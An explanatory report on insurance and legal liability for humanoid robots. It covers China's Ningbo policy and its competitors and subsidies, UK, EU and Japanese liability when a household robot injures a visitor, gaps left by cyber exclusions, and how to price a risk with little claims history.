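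The policy is called Ji Zhi Bao (机智保), according to Xue's *人形机器人“上保险”* (2026), an article in the China Securities Journal. *Jizhi* means quick-witted, and its two characters also appear in the Chinese words for "machine" and "intelligence". *Bao* is short for insurance.

Ningbo is a manufacturing city in eastern China with a growing humanoid robot industry. China Daily's *Ningbo companies ramp up application of humanoid robots* (2025) described a local innovation centre preparing to mass-produce a security robot that could run at 9 km/h, and local firms such as Joyson Electronics and Tuopu that were entering the field. They were potential customers for CPIC's local branch, and the city had an interest in helping them pay for such a policy.

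### What the Ningbo policy covers

CPIC has published its terms, but neither Tokio Marine company appears to have done so. The main document is *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）条款* (2026), from 中国太保产险, the group's property insurer. It doesn't use the name Ji Zhi Bao, but it covers the same region and risks. Its registration number seems to contain the date 19 November 2025, so the first customers may have had slightly different terms.

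Anyone who owns, manages or uses a humanoid robot can buy the policy. Its broad definition of a humanoid includes half-body, wheeled and collaborative robots that can perceive their surroundings and make decisions, so an AI-controlled arm on a workbench might qualify.

The cover for the robot itself comes in two parts, and a customer can buy either or both. The first pays for damage from natural disasters and accidents, such as a fire or a spectator knocking the robot off a stage. It excludes theft, operator error, design faults and any damage not caused by an outside force. The second pays for sudden accidents caused by things such as operator error, defective design or materials, and short circuits. A customer with only the first part would therefore not be covered if a robot lost its balance, which is probably the most common way for a humanoid to break.

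Even the second part excludes wear and any loss the maker or supplier must cover by law or contract. Unlike the 2020 British home wording, the policy has no general cyber exclusion, so an accident after a software error could fall under the second part's catch-all for other causes. Neither part pays for indirect losses, so a rental firm could claim for a robot's broken leg but not for the bookings it had to cancel. The policy also doesn't pay for a substitute robot, whereas the Japanese policy does.

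Under the published terms, the main policy excludes all compensation owed to third parties, and liability cover is an add-on, although reports of the launch describe property damage and third-party liability as a single package. 中国太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）附加第三者责任保险条款* (2026) pays for third parties' injuries and direct property damage if the policyholder is legally liable and the robot was being used by the policyholder or someone with their permission.

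The add-on excludes harm to third parties during competitions, testing or training. Garlick, citing Madhok, described Ji Zhi Bao as covering a robot from testing through deployment. That may be true of damage to the robot, since the main terms have no such exclusion, but a company whose prototype injures a visitor during a test would need other liability cover.

A second add-on, 中国太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）附加周边财产损失保险条款* (2026), covers the policyholder's own property around the robot if it is directly connected with the robot's operation. A charging station should qualify, but a living-room carpet probably would not. Adrian Flux's claim to be the first in the world to protect the home as well as the robot may therefore still be true, though the difference between the policies is smaller than it first seemed.

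Makers and sellers have a separate policy. Under CPIC's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用责任保险条款* (2026), the insurer pays when a defect in a robot or one of its components causes injury or property damage and the maker is liable. The premium is a percentage of the robot's sale price. The policy excludes product recalls and mistakes by the user.

### Why insure a robot for three days?

Many humanoid robots in China work at events for a few days at a time. Leng lists shows, shop promotions and tourist sites as the leading uses of rented robots, followed by smaller markets such as company parties, weddings, security patrols and school science events. The rental firm often sends an operator, but some customers rent only the robot.

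The size of this market is uncertain. Leng quotes Liang Zhenqing, co-founder of the rental platform Wanji Yizu, as estimating rentals of all kinds of robots at about 1 billion yuan (roughly $140 million) in 2025, with industry forecasts of more than 10 billion yuan in 2026. Zhao and Pan's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026), in the Legal Daily, cites a count of 153,000 companies connected with robot rental in April 2026. The 2025 revenue would average about 6,500 yuan per company, which would not pay one employee for long, so most of these companies must rent out very few robots, if any.

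A short policy suits someone who has a robot for a weekend, a factory that is trying one for a month, or a small rental firm whose only humanoid is in storage for most of the year. The insurer benefits too, because it can ask where the robot is going, and a humanoid is safer in a flat exhibition hall than on wet steps. The main CPIC terms cover a robot only at the address or within the area named in the policy.

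The following example uses invented figures. A rental firm owns a humanoid worth 200,000 yuan, and an annual policy for damage and liability costs 6,000 yuan. The insurer expects a typical robot to work 90 days a year and to have nearly all its accidents on those days. It sets aside 4,500 yuan of the premium for claims, or 50 yuan per working day. A three-day policy therefore costs 240 yuan, with 150 yuan for claims and 90 yuan for administration.

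Three days' share of the annual premium would be only 49 yuan, which is too little for three-day cover. The annual premium is lower per day because it includes days when the robot is in its crate, whereas a three-day customer buys cover only for days when it is out among people.

With ten three-day bookings a year, the firm would pay 2,400 yuan for short policies, 3,600 less than for the annual policy. The two options cost the same at 25 bookings, and at 30 the short policies would cost more, at 7,200 yuan. Large rental platforms with busy fleets should therefore prefer annual cover.

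CPIC's actual daily prices do not appear to be public. Its published terms set a period of one year unless the parties agree otherwise. Under the refund table in those terms, when a customer cancels, CPIC counts any part of a month as a full month and charges 10% of the annual premium for it. If the firm in the example bought the annual policy and cancelled after three days, it would pay 600 yuan, two and a half times the price of the three-day policy.

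Short-term cover could also help with deposits. According to Zhao and Pan, the deposit for an ordinary humanoid is usually several thousand yuan, while for some high-end models it is close to the robot's full price. In October 2025 a customer in Hunan rented a robot without an operator, and the owner kept part of the deposit after finding a stiff joint in its arm. The customer sued, saying the joint had been stiff on delivery. The owner, who had kept poor records, returned the money. A rental firm that insures its robots has less need to keep a customer's deposit, though insurance would not have established when the joint went stiff.

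### What other insurers have sold

The most active competitor is PICC, the property insurer of the People's Insurance Company of China group. Its robot policy covers damage from disasters, operator error, electrical faults and network causes, as well as third-party liability. PICC also insured the second World Humanoid Robot Games, which ended on 26 August 2026, with a package that included liability cover for AI services.

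Ping An has a modular policy in which customers add optional cover to a basic package. Xue reports that its contracts also allow regular price reviews based on actual losses. In 2026, the online insurer ZhongAn registered terms for damage to "embodied" robots (the Chinese term is close to "physical AI"). 众安保险's *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026) covers collisions, falls and operator error, and its list of insurable machines includes cleaning and companion robots for the home. But the policyholder apparently must be a legally established organisation, which would exclude ordinary families.

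In September 2026, CPIC issued a Beijing maker of robot hands what it called China's first policy for a key robot component.

The table collects published figures for individual policies from the Hangzhou government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025), Yang's *具身智能机器人能上保险了* (2026), Yan Shu's *宇树机器人登泰山被担架抬下山，保险到底管不管？* (2026) and Leng.

| Policy | What it insures | Published amounts | Source |
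|---|---|---|---|
| Hubei, November 2025 | Two 60 kg humanoids at a business incubator, for one year | Premium of about 5,000 yuan per robot; maximum payout 500,000 yuan | Hangzhou government |
| PICC, Yangtze Delta, by June 2026 | More than 470 humanoids on a rental platform | Up to nearly 400,000 yuan per robot for repairs | Leng |
| CPIC, Shaanxi, June 2026 | A robot with wheeled legs, and a stage robot at another company | 280,000 and 409,000 yuan | Yang |
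| CPIC, Yunnan, autumn 2026 | 31 robots, including humanoids, robot dogs and fighting robots | 2.12 million yuan in total | Yan Shu |
| PICC, Mount Tai, November 2026 | People and robots in a stair-climbing race | 750 million yuan in total | Yan Shu |

Only the Hubei policy has a published premium, which is 1% of the maximum payout if the 500,000 yuan applies to each robot, or 2% if the two robots share it. The Mount Tai total is the maximum payout for the whole event, including injuries to people. One of the robots in the race, a Unitree G1, has a list price of about 209,000 yuan.

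That G1 overheated on the course, which has more than 3,100 steps, and staff carried it down on a stretcher. Yan Shu points out that withdrawing from a race is not in itself an insured loss. PICC would pay only if the heat had damaged the hardware and the policy covered that damage.

Documented claims are few and small. In February 2026, a robot belonging to the rental platform Qingtianzu fell over while working in Shanghai, breaking a camera and other parts. PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan on 17 April, in what the Chinese press called the country's first claim on a policy of this kind. More payments on similar policies followed by the end of the month, but their amounts do not seem to be public. The first payout was more than a year's premium at the Hubei price. An insurer charging 5,000 yuan would lose money if the average robot had one such fall a year.

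Sales also seem modest. In Hu's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai, an employee of an unnamed insurer says that the products are still immature and that her company negotiates most policies individually. Rental firms are the most eager to buy its liability cover, she says, but even they do not buy much.

### Subsidies and shared risk

The Chinese government wants this market to grow. In March 2026, the national financial regulator and three other departments included humanoid robot insurance in their framework for technology insurance. Local governments also pay part of the premium.

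Ningbo pays up to 80% of the premium for companies that insure humanoid robots, up to 2 million yuan, if the premium rate is 3% or less. The city's 2024 draft rules for research insurance, *宁波市科技创新保险补贴实施细则（征求意见稿）*, had already proposed a similar subsidy of up to 60% of premiums. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a state-backed industrial zone, pays half the premium on complete robots, up to 1 million yuan a year.

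At a 3% rate, the premium for the hypothetical 200,000-yuan robot would be 6,000 yuan. With the full Ningbo subsidy, the city would pay 4,800 yuan and the company 1,200. In the Beijing zone, the subsidy would cover half, or 3,000 yuan. Ningbo's subsidy cap would be enough for about 416 such robots.

The 3% condition stops insurers from raising their prices and letting the city pay. But a company loses the whole subsidy if its rate is even slightly above 3%. If an insurer charged 3.5% for a robot that performs backflips, the company would have to pay the full premium of 7,000 yuan, nearly six times the subsidised price. Insurers may respond by charging 3% and covering less, or by refusing to insure the riskiest robots.

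Elsewhere, public bodies help to organise the cover. CPIC developed the Shaanxi policy with a technology investment company as part of a provincial insurance scheme. One of the first customers also got 1 million yuan of cover for research costs.

Beijing has a pool in which several insurers share the same risk, so that none bears a large loss alone. PICC leads it, with JD Allianz and Sunshine as partners, and it began on 1 September 2026 under the guidance of the city's financial regulator and other departments. 阿尔法工场's *人保财险北京市分公司牵头落地北京智能机器人共保体全市首单* (2026) describes the first policy as an extended warranty for a batch of wheeled robots that a leasing company owns. It pays for repairs and replacements after the manufacturer's warranty expires. Precision parts in robots wear out quickly, so this may be more useful to the leasing company than another fire policy. It is also riskier for the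 insurers, because parts are much more likely to wear out than to be damaged by fire.

### Did insurance put more robots to work?

Insurers and officials often argue that companies hold back from using robots because they fear the cost of an accident, and that insurance removes this fear. CPIC's *中国太保产险首发具身智能机器人关键零部件保险* (2026) claims that the company's products have effectively solved the problem of customers who don't dare use robots, worry about breaking them and can't afford the compensation, but it gives no figures on how many customers changed their minds.

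Liang's account is better evidence, because his company rents out robots and does not sell insurance. He told Leng that with insurance, the platform no longer had to bear every loss itself and was much more confident about expanding to other cities and taking on large events. This is plausible because a platform with hundreds of machines could lose a lot of money in one bad month. But Liang did not say how many bookings depended on the insurance, and he has a reason to praise it in a newspaper because he also values it as a way to win business partners' trust.

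Stronger evidence suggests that a lack of insurance was not holding back robot rentals. Most of the rental operators Zhao and Pan interviewed did not know how to insure a robot but rented them out anyway. In Wuhan in May 2026, a robot fell and damaged its camera after an operator's mistake, and the rental firm paid for the repair. In Hangzhou in December 2025, a humanoid lost its balance on a red carpet at a restaurant opening and smashed a drinks machine. The rental firm and the organiser argued over whose fault it was, then shared the loss. Leng also reports that few customers ask about insurance, though people in the industry blame this on inexperience.

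Insurance cannot have caused most of the rush to register robot rental companies in 2025, because CPIC launched its policy only in the autumn. About 38,200 companies connected with robot rental registered that year, 55.7% more than the year before, though many of them may never have rented out a robot.

Insurance may still matter more in the next stage of robot use. A shop can risk a broken drinks machine, but the organiser of a race on a crowded mountain may refuse to go ahead without liability cover. A good test would compare robot use in Ningbo, where the city pays most of the premium, with use in a similar city that has no subsidy, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

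Any such test would also have to account for direct government pressure to use robots. In June 2026 the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies launched a national programme to put humanoids into real workplaces, and encouraged leasing and payment by results to make them cheaper to try. The programme's planning form, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）* (2026), has a column for the number of robots each participant aims to have in use by November 2026. The sample entry is for ten robots that plug in high-voltage test connectors at a battery factory. A state-owned company with such a target has a reason to deploy robots whether or not it can insure them.

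## Who pays when a robot hurts someone

Suppose a humanoid robot carrying a tray in a British home falls on a visitor and breaks her wrist. She is a self-employed translator and loses six weeks of work. She claims £15,000 for the injury and lost earnings, plus £900 for the laptop in her bag, which she uses mostly for work.

The cause of the fall determines who owes her the £15,900, but the fall looks the same whatever the cause. An attacker may have taken control of the robot over the internet, the maker may have sent it a faulty update the night before, or the owner may have set it up wrongly.

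### What the visitor has to prove

English law gives the visitor two ways to claim. One is negligence, for which she must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). An owner plainly owes a guest some care, so the argument will mostly be about whether the owner was careless. Owning the robot is not enough to make someone liable. Employers have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but nobody is liable for a robot's actions in the same way, because AI is not a legal person.

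Whittaker is summarising a July 2026 statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge. The statement does not bind the courts, but it is a useful guide because they have decided very few AI cases. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks the developer "and/or deployer" of an AI system is highly likely to be liable for harm from its autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce probably had businesses in mind, but this might worry owners, because a family that leaves a robot to work unsupervised could arguably be a deployer too.

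The visitor's other option is to claim under the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*. She must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused at least part of it, but she does not have to prove that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The court considers the instructions and warnings, how people might reasonably use the product, and when the maker supplied it. Makers cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a clause in the robot's terms of service would not defeat her claim.

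The Act applies to the manufacturer, to a company that puts its own brand on the robot, and to a business that imports it into the UK to sell. Importers matter because most humanoids come from abroad. Геворкян (2026), in *Робот ошибся — кто заплатит*, cites an estimate that Chinese makers supplied more than 90% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. But if the owner ordered the robot directly from an overseas maker, there may be no importer, and the visitor would have to claim against the maker abroad. A British retailer would be liable under the Act only if it failed to identify the maker, the importer or its own supplier when the visitor asked.

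People who live with the robot can also claim under the Act, including the owner's child, whose injuries the owner's liability cover would probably exclude.

Japan has a similar pair of laws. Article 709 of the Civil Code makes people pay for harm they cause intentionally or negligently. Hironaka, Kawabata and Takahata explain in *Japan* that victims of defective products had difficulty with such claims, so Japan passed a separate law to help them. Under that law, the *Product Liability Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 1994), the victim has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2025) notes that the Act also covers company property, so a hospital could claim for a scanner that a defective robot knocked over.

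The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) goes further than the UK Act in helping injured people prove their claims. It applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, while earlier ones stay under the 1985 directive, which the UK Act also follows. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court must presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

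A robot falling over while walking down a hallway looks like an obvious malfunction. If it injured a visitor to a flat in Paris, the accident itself could therefore provide much of the evidence for her claim.

| | UK Act | Japanese Act | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is software alone a product? | Probably not | Probably not, since the Act applies to movable goods | Yes |
| Is the maker liable for a defect that arrives in an update? | It may have a defence | Unclear | Yes, if the update was under its control |
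| Can the visitor claim for her laptop? | No, because she uses it mainly for work | Yes | Yes, unless she uses it only for work |
| Is there a minimum for property claims? | Yes, the loss must exceed £275 | No | No |

The UK Act may change, though not soon. Freshfields' *UK product liability reform* (2025) describes a false start in 2023, when the government raised possible reform in a wider consultation on product safety. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, a new consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The commission provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products, treat a download as a supply, and allow compensation for property used both privately and professionally, such as the laptop. It also proposes that courts presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. It expects to publish its final recommendations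 in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them, so the existing law will probably still apply when the first household humanoids arrive in Britain.

Japan is at an earlier stage. In 2025 the Cabinet Office (内閣府) recorded only one amendment to the country's Product Liability Act, on time limits. In June 2026 the government was still hearing views on how the law should respond to digital products, when 安藤 (2026), a consultant from the insurance group Sompo, presented *コンサルティング事業者からみた製造物責任法の現状と課題*.

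### If an attacker took control

In a Japanese demonstration, a hacker made a dog-shaped robot suddenly fall over, according to News On Japan's *Physical AI Brings New Promise but Raises Hacking Risks*, which is based on a September 2026 report by the broadcaster TBS. A humanoid is unlikely to be steadier, since it has two legs rather than four. The report does not identify the model, and one staged attack does not show how often real ones will happen.

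The attacker is liable to the visitor, but she will probably never find him, and no insurer will pay on his behalf. She therefore has to seek compensation from the owner and the maker.

The owner is liable only if she was careless, for example by ignoring repeated prompts to replace the factory password. The visitor must also show that the attacker got in using the factory password. If the owner followed the manual, she probably owes nothing.

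The taskforce thinks that someone who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented it. Under the 1987 Act, the court would look at how secure the robot was, regardless of whether the maker had been careless. If every unit left the factory with the same password and no prompt to change it, the robot was probably defective. If the attacker used a flaw that no maker could have been expected to discover at the time, the maker has a defence.

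The new EU rules are tougher on makers. Courts consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. An attacker's part in an accident does not reduce what the maker owes an injured visitor.

Under Japan's Product Liability Act, a court would ask whether the robot had the safety such a product should normally have. The Act does not mention cyber attacks. A hospital that carelessly left its delivery robot open to such an attack could be liable under the Civil Code, and its own liability insurer would then pay first.

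In the British home, the visitor will probably claim against the owner first because she knows who the owner is. The owner passes the claim to her liability insurer, under a robot policy if she has one and her home policy if not. The insurer pays if the owner was careless and no exclusion applies. If the owner was not careless, the insurer may pay for a lawyer to defend her, but it pays the visitor nothing. The visitor then has to claim against the maker, which may have product liability insurance. If the maker isn't liable either, the visitor has to rely on her own savings and insurance.

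An insurer that has paid the visitor can try to reclaim a share from anyone else who was liable for the same harm. Suppose the owner and the maker are both liable, and a court holds the owner 25% responsible and the maker 75%. The visitor can claim the full £15,000 for her injury from either of them. If the owner's insurer pays, it can reclaim £11,250 from the maker. It probably can't reclaim any of the £900 for the laptop, because the maker is not liable for that under the 1987 Act.

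If the owner was blameless, her insurer had no reason to pay the visitor. So when an insurer tries to reclaim money after a liability claim, the question is usually how to divide the blame.

The British government may also make software companies liable for more of these attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government promised in its October budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The consultation may have little to do with injuries, since it comes after economic damage such as the hack of Jaguar Land Rover, which cost Britain an estimated £1.9 billion.

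### If the maker sent a faulty update

Suppose the owner bought the robot in January and it walked safely until May. One night the maker installed an update that changed how the robot places its feet on rugs, and the next afternoon the robot fell on the visitor.

The owner is probably not liable, because she didn't write the update and had no reason to distrust it. She would more likely be liable if she had watched the robot stumble all morning and then handed it the tray.

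The maker has a defence under the 1987 Act if the defect did not exist when it supplied the robot. It did so in January, before anyone had written the faulty code. The visitor could argue that the update was a defective product, but the taskforce thinks pure software is unlikely to count as goods under current law. She could also argue that the robot was defective from the start because it had no safe way to test an update before using it to walk. That argument is stronger if people were already entitled to expect such a safeguard in January.

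If these arguments fail, she has to prove negligence, for instance by showing that the maker barely tested the update. She may have a reasonable chance, because the taskforce considers the developer of a narrowly targeted application likely to be liable, and software that makes one model of robot walk is very narrow. But she would need the maker's test records and an expert to explain them, which is a lot of trouble and expense for a £15,000 claim.

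A Japanese claimant could face the same difficulty because the Japanese Act refers to a defect in the "delivered product", and the time of delivery is one of the factors courts consider. She might have to prove negligence under the Civil Code.

The new EU directive removes the maker's defence when the defect comes from software or an update the maker controls. Someone hurt by a falling robot could therefore have a fairly easy claim in Dublin but a hard one in Liverpool, where the directive doesn't apply.

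Since the owner isn't liable, the compensation should come from the maker or its product liability insurer. The owner's robot policy might still cover the repair if the fall broke the robot's arm. The owner's insurer couldn't recover that money under the UK Act or the EU directive, because neither covers damage to the defective product itself. It would have to rely on the owner's rights against the seller under the contract of sale. Japan's Act excludes damage to the product only when the defect causes no other harm.

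The visitor may also have insurance that replaces her lost earnings. If the insurer pays her and takes over her legal rights, the EU directive explicitly allows it to claim from the maker.

In Britain, a visitor hurt by a household robot may wait a long time for payment while the owner's insurer and the maker argue over who is liable. The insurer of an automated car must pay the victim before arguing with the maker, but no such rule covers household robots.

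### If the owner set it up wrongly

In the simplest version, the manual told the owner to mark every loose rug on the robot's map, but she skipped that step because she wanted to see the robot carry a tray.

Whittaker notes that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A fall is foreseeable when the manual warns about rugs. The visitor has to prove that the owner was careless and that the unmarked rug caused the fall. The owner's liability cover then pays the whole £15,900, unless an exclusion applies. That sum includes the laptop because the 1987 Act's restriction on work equipment doesn't apply to negligence claims.

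The insurer usually bears this loss because it can't reclaim the money from its own customer. It may be able to reclaim some of it from an installer who did the set-up, or from the maker if the instructions were poor. Under the 1987 Act, a court considers what people might reasonably be expected to do with a product. If half of all buyers skipped the rug step because it was three menus deep in the app, the robot may also have been defective.

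Under the new EU directive, the owner's mistake would not reduce the maker's liability to the visitor if the robot was also defective. The maker would have to pay her in full and could then seek a share from the owner under national law.

A court could also reduce the visitor's compensation if she was partly at fault, for example because she tried to dance with the robot after the owner had told her to keep clear. A 20% reduction would leave her with £12,720. The taskforce says this defence, called contributory negligence, can never defeat a claim entirely. The law firm Mills & Reeve says courts are less likely to find non-commercial users of AI negligent.

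For businesses, a mistake in set-up may have a broader meaning. Briefing slides for a Japanese economy ministry study group (2025) report wide support among its members for changing how negligence is judged when AI inspects goods. The focus would move from whether a person checked each result to how the company designed and ran the system. The members stressed that the change did not mean a lighter duty. If courts applied the same reasoning to a hospital's delivery robot, they would look at which corridors the hospital let it use and what staff did after earlier near misses.

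### How to prove the cause

Much of the evidence comes from telemetry, the operating data the robot records and sends to its maker or operator. Good records include the software version, the settings, the commands the robot received and its movements in the seconds before the fall. A command from an unfamiliar source suggests an attack. A new software version suggests a faulty update, especially if other robots started tripping over rugs on the same day. If the rug is missing from the map, the owner may have made a mistake.

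A robot can hurt someone for more than one reason. For example, an update might open a security hole that an attacker then uses on a robot whose owner never changed the password. English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. According to Whittaker, they can instead ask whether that conduct materially contributed to the harm.

The maker will often hold most of the data because the robot sends it to the maker's servers. In a business, the company that operates the robots may have a copy. A household has the robot but probably no way to read its logs. The company an injured visitor is most likely to sue therefore often holds the best evidence, and it has more reason to produce a log that shows an unmarked rug than one that shows a bad update.

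Under the new EU rules, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the maker disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the maker refuses to disclose, the court will presume its product was defective. English courts can order disclosure too, but the 1987 Act contains no such presumption. The Law Commission says reported cases suggest that claimants may have significant difficulty proving defect and causation, particularly where the technology is complex.

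Lawyers disagree about how much AI complicates product liability cases. The taskforce said in its draft statement that it would not expect an AI system to do so, and compared the situation to a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house, where the precise reason for the fire is immaterial. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, called the statement misleading and argued that AI would make it harder to identify the right defendant. APIL has the better argument in this example, because a robot with no defect can fall over if its owner set it up badly, whereas a fridge that bursts into flames is almost certainly defective.

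Independent monitoring could help. According to Hinton, Yoav Levy's company Upstream, which is expanding from connected vehicles into robots, uses the data each machine already sends to build a profile of its normal behaviour. Levy argues that data from thousands of machines may make a fault obvious even when it can't be seen in one. That seems right for a bad software update, but less so for a hazard in one place, such as a misplaced rug. Levy is selling this service, and he did not explain what happens when a machine sends very little data. The insurers MSI and Nationwide have invested in Upstream, but the company would not say whether either uses its data to decide whom to insure or what to charge.

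Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their products, and a full notification within 72 hours. Upstream says the rules cover robots sold in the EU. If the maker had sent a warning a week before the visitor's accident, it could hardly deny knowing about the vulnerability. But she may never see the warning, because it goes to the authorities. The reporting duty also doesn't help establish whether a faulty update or a bad set-up caused an accident when no attacker was involved.

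### How two exclusions leave a gap

Andrew Hill of WTW warned about a gap between property policies that exclude cyber attacks and cyber policies that exclude property damage. A small café with both policies could still be uninsured for damage caused by a cyber attack. Suppose an attacker makes the café's robot smash an £8,000 espresso machine, and it costs another £2,000 to investigate the attack and clean the robot's software. The cyber policy may cover the £2,000, but the café has to pay the £8,000.

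Both insurers' positions are reasonable, because the property insurer set its price for fires and floods and the cyber insurer set its price for lost data. Neither price accounts for a data problem that makes a robot cause physical damage.

Since 2020, the Lloyd's insurance market in London has required first-party property policies to state whether they cover losses from cyber causes. This rule makes a gap easier to find, but a clearly worded exclusion still leaves the café without cover. The café could ask the property insurer to cover physical damage from an attack, or the cyber insurer to drop its exclusion.

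A similar problem arises if the robot injures a customer. Hinton cites WTW as saying that cyber policies usually limit bodily injury cover to mental anguish and emotional distress. The café's general liability policy would therefore have to cover a broken wrist, but it might have its own cyber exclusion.

The cyber exclusion in the 2020 home insurance wording, read literally, could alone defeat all three versions of the visitor's claim.

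Hill told Garlick that exclusions that mention AI specifically remain "relatively uncommon" but can significantly affect cover where they exist. Hill did not give figures, so this is one experienced broker's impression. Even without such an exclusion, a robot owner can lose her cover through an old clause about software or faulty design.

### Does a robot need its own policy?

Hill would start with the policies a business already has. If it is unclear whether they cover a loss, the broker should ask the insurer whether it intends to cover it and, if necessary, have the wording amended before anything goes wrong. If no insurer will fill a gap, the client should know about it. Hill also suggests looking at the specialist AI insurance market.

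The best argument for his approach is that robots will mostly cause the kinds of losses liability insurers have long paid for, such as broken wrists. Existing policies may also have generous limits, such as the £2 million for personal liability in the 2020 home wording, and changing a sentence in one of them may cost less than buying another policy. A separate robot policy could also lead to disputes between the home insurer and the robot insurer over who should pay, for example if the robot trips over the family dog and falls on the visitor.

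Insurers that sell dedicated policies also have a good argument, because it is difficult to prove what caused the harm. If a single policy covers the robot, the home and the owner's liability after an attack, a bad update or a set-up mistake, the owner can claim without first working out which one happened. Her insurer can pay for the broken robot and then investigate, with more money and expertise than she has. Insurers can also sell the policy with the robot. Геворкян reports that Ping An includes the price of its policy in the robot's lease payments, so the customer can't forget to buy it.

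The dedicated policy loses this advantage if it excludes one of the causes. A robot policy that excluded hacking and software faults would be worse for the owner than a home policy with its cyber exclusion removed. A buyer cannot tell how Tokio Marine's two policies treat these causes without seeing their wording.

The two approaches may not differ much in practice. The UK robot cover, sold through Adrian Flux's home insurance, may be an amended home policy with a new name. An owner would do better to get the insurer's written answer on each of the three versions of the accident than to worry about the policy's name.

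Neither approach helps the visitor if nobody is legally liable for her injury. Many American home policies pay a modest amount towards a guest's medical bills regardless of fault. A robot insurer could offer similar cover, but the reports of Tokio Marine's policies do not mention it.

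## How to price a risk with almost no claims history

An insurer builds a premium from the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size. It then has to leave room for its own costs and profit:

*premium = expected loss ÷ (1 − share of the premium kept for costs and profit)*

The following example uses invented figures. A household robot has a 4% chance each year of an accident that damages it, and the average repair costs $5,000, so the expected loss from damage is $200 a year. It also has a 0.1% chance of injuring someone whom the owner has to compensate, at an average of $100,000, which adds $100. If the insurer keeps 35% of each premium for costs and profit, the other 65% has to cover the $300. The premium is therefore $300 ÷ 0.65, or about $462. (Adding 35% to $300 gives only $405, which is too little, because taking 35% out of $405 leaves $263 for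 claims.)

The damage rate is fairly easy to check. If it is 4% a year, an insurer with 1,000 robots can expect about 40 damage claims in the first year, enough to tell 4% from 8%. But the insurer can expect only one injury in that time, so the injury rate will take the longest to check, even though injuries cost the most.

### What a year without injuries shows

If those 1,000 robots go a whole year without injuring anyone, that is only weak evidence that the 0.1% estimate was too pessimistic. Even if the true annual rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance of a year with no injuries. At 0.3%, the chance is still about 5%.

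Statisticians often use 5% as the cut-off, so they would say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by setting the upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* robot-years with no injury. The three is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up, and the 20 comes from the 5% cut-off, which is 1 in 20.

At 0.3%, the expected cost of injuries triples to $300, the total expected loss rises to $500, and the premium becomes about $769. So a perfect first year is consistent with a fair price of $769, $462, or well below $462.

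If the true rate of injury claims were 0.3% a year, an insurer that charged $462 per robot would have $300,000 from 1,000 robots to pay an average of $500,000 a year in claims. With only 100 robots, it would have no injury claims in about three years out of four, so it could charge far too little and still look profitable.

An insurer needs 3,000 robot-years without an injury to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. An insurer covering 300 household robots would need ten years to reach that total, and by then it would be insuring quite different machines.

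The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, but an insurer doesn't have to charge for the worst case. It can use credibility weighting, which combines its original guess with what has happened since. If it gives its 0.1% guess the same weight as 2,000 robot-years of data, it starts as though it had already seen two injuries. After 1,000 more robot-years with no injury, the estimate falls to two injuries in 3,000 robot-years and the premium falls to $410. Three injuries in that time would have raised the premium to $564.

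The insurer also has to judge how much weight to give its first guess, and with so little claims experience, much of the price depends on that choice. If it had given the guess the weight of only 200 robot-years, the two premiums would have been $333 and $718.

The average size of a claim is uncertain too. Claims could average $100,000 because nine in ten injuries cost $10,000 and one in ten costs $910,000. After five claims, the insurer would have a 59% chance of having seen only small ones, and might think the average was $10,000.

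### The accident record

The best-documented injury happened in Xiangyang, in central China, on 12 November 2025. According to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a five-year-old girl on a kindergarten visit to the city's science museum lost four teeth when a robot hit her in the face with a spinning kick. A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance during a rehearsal. The girl's mother said that there were no barriers, and that nobody had given the family the operator's training records or the robot's logs.

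The size of the claim was harder to settle than the cause. According to 第一财经's *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026), the parents estimated their past and future costs at more than 420,000 yuan (about $59,000), then asked for 150,000. The company that ran the show offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical bills and called it humanitarian aid rather than compensation. Much of the difference was over scar and dental treatment that the girl may need when she is older. An insurer would have had to set its 2026 prices without knowing what this 2025 accident would cost.

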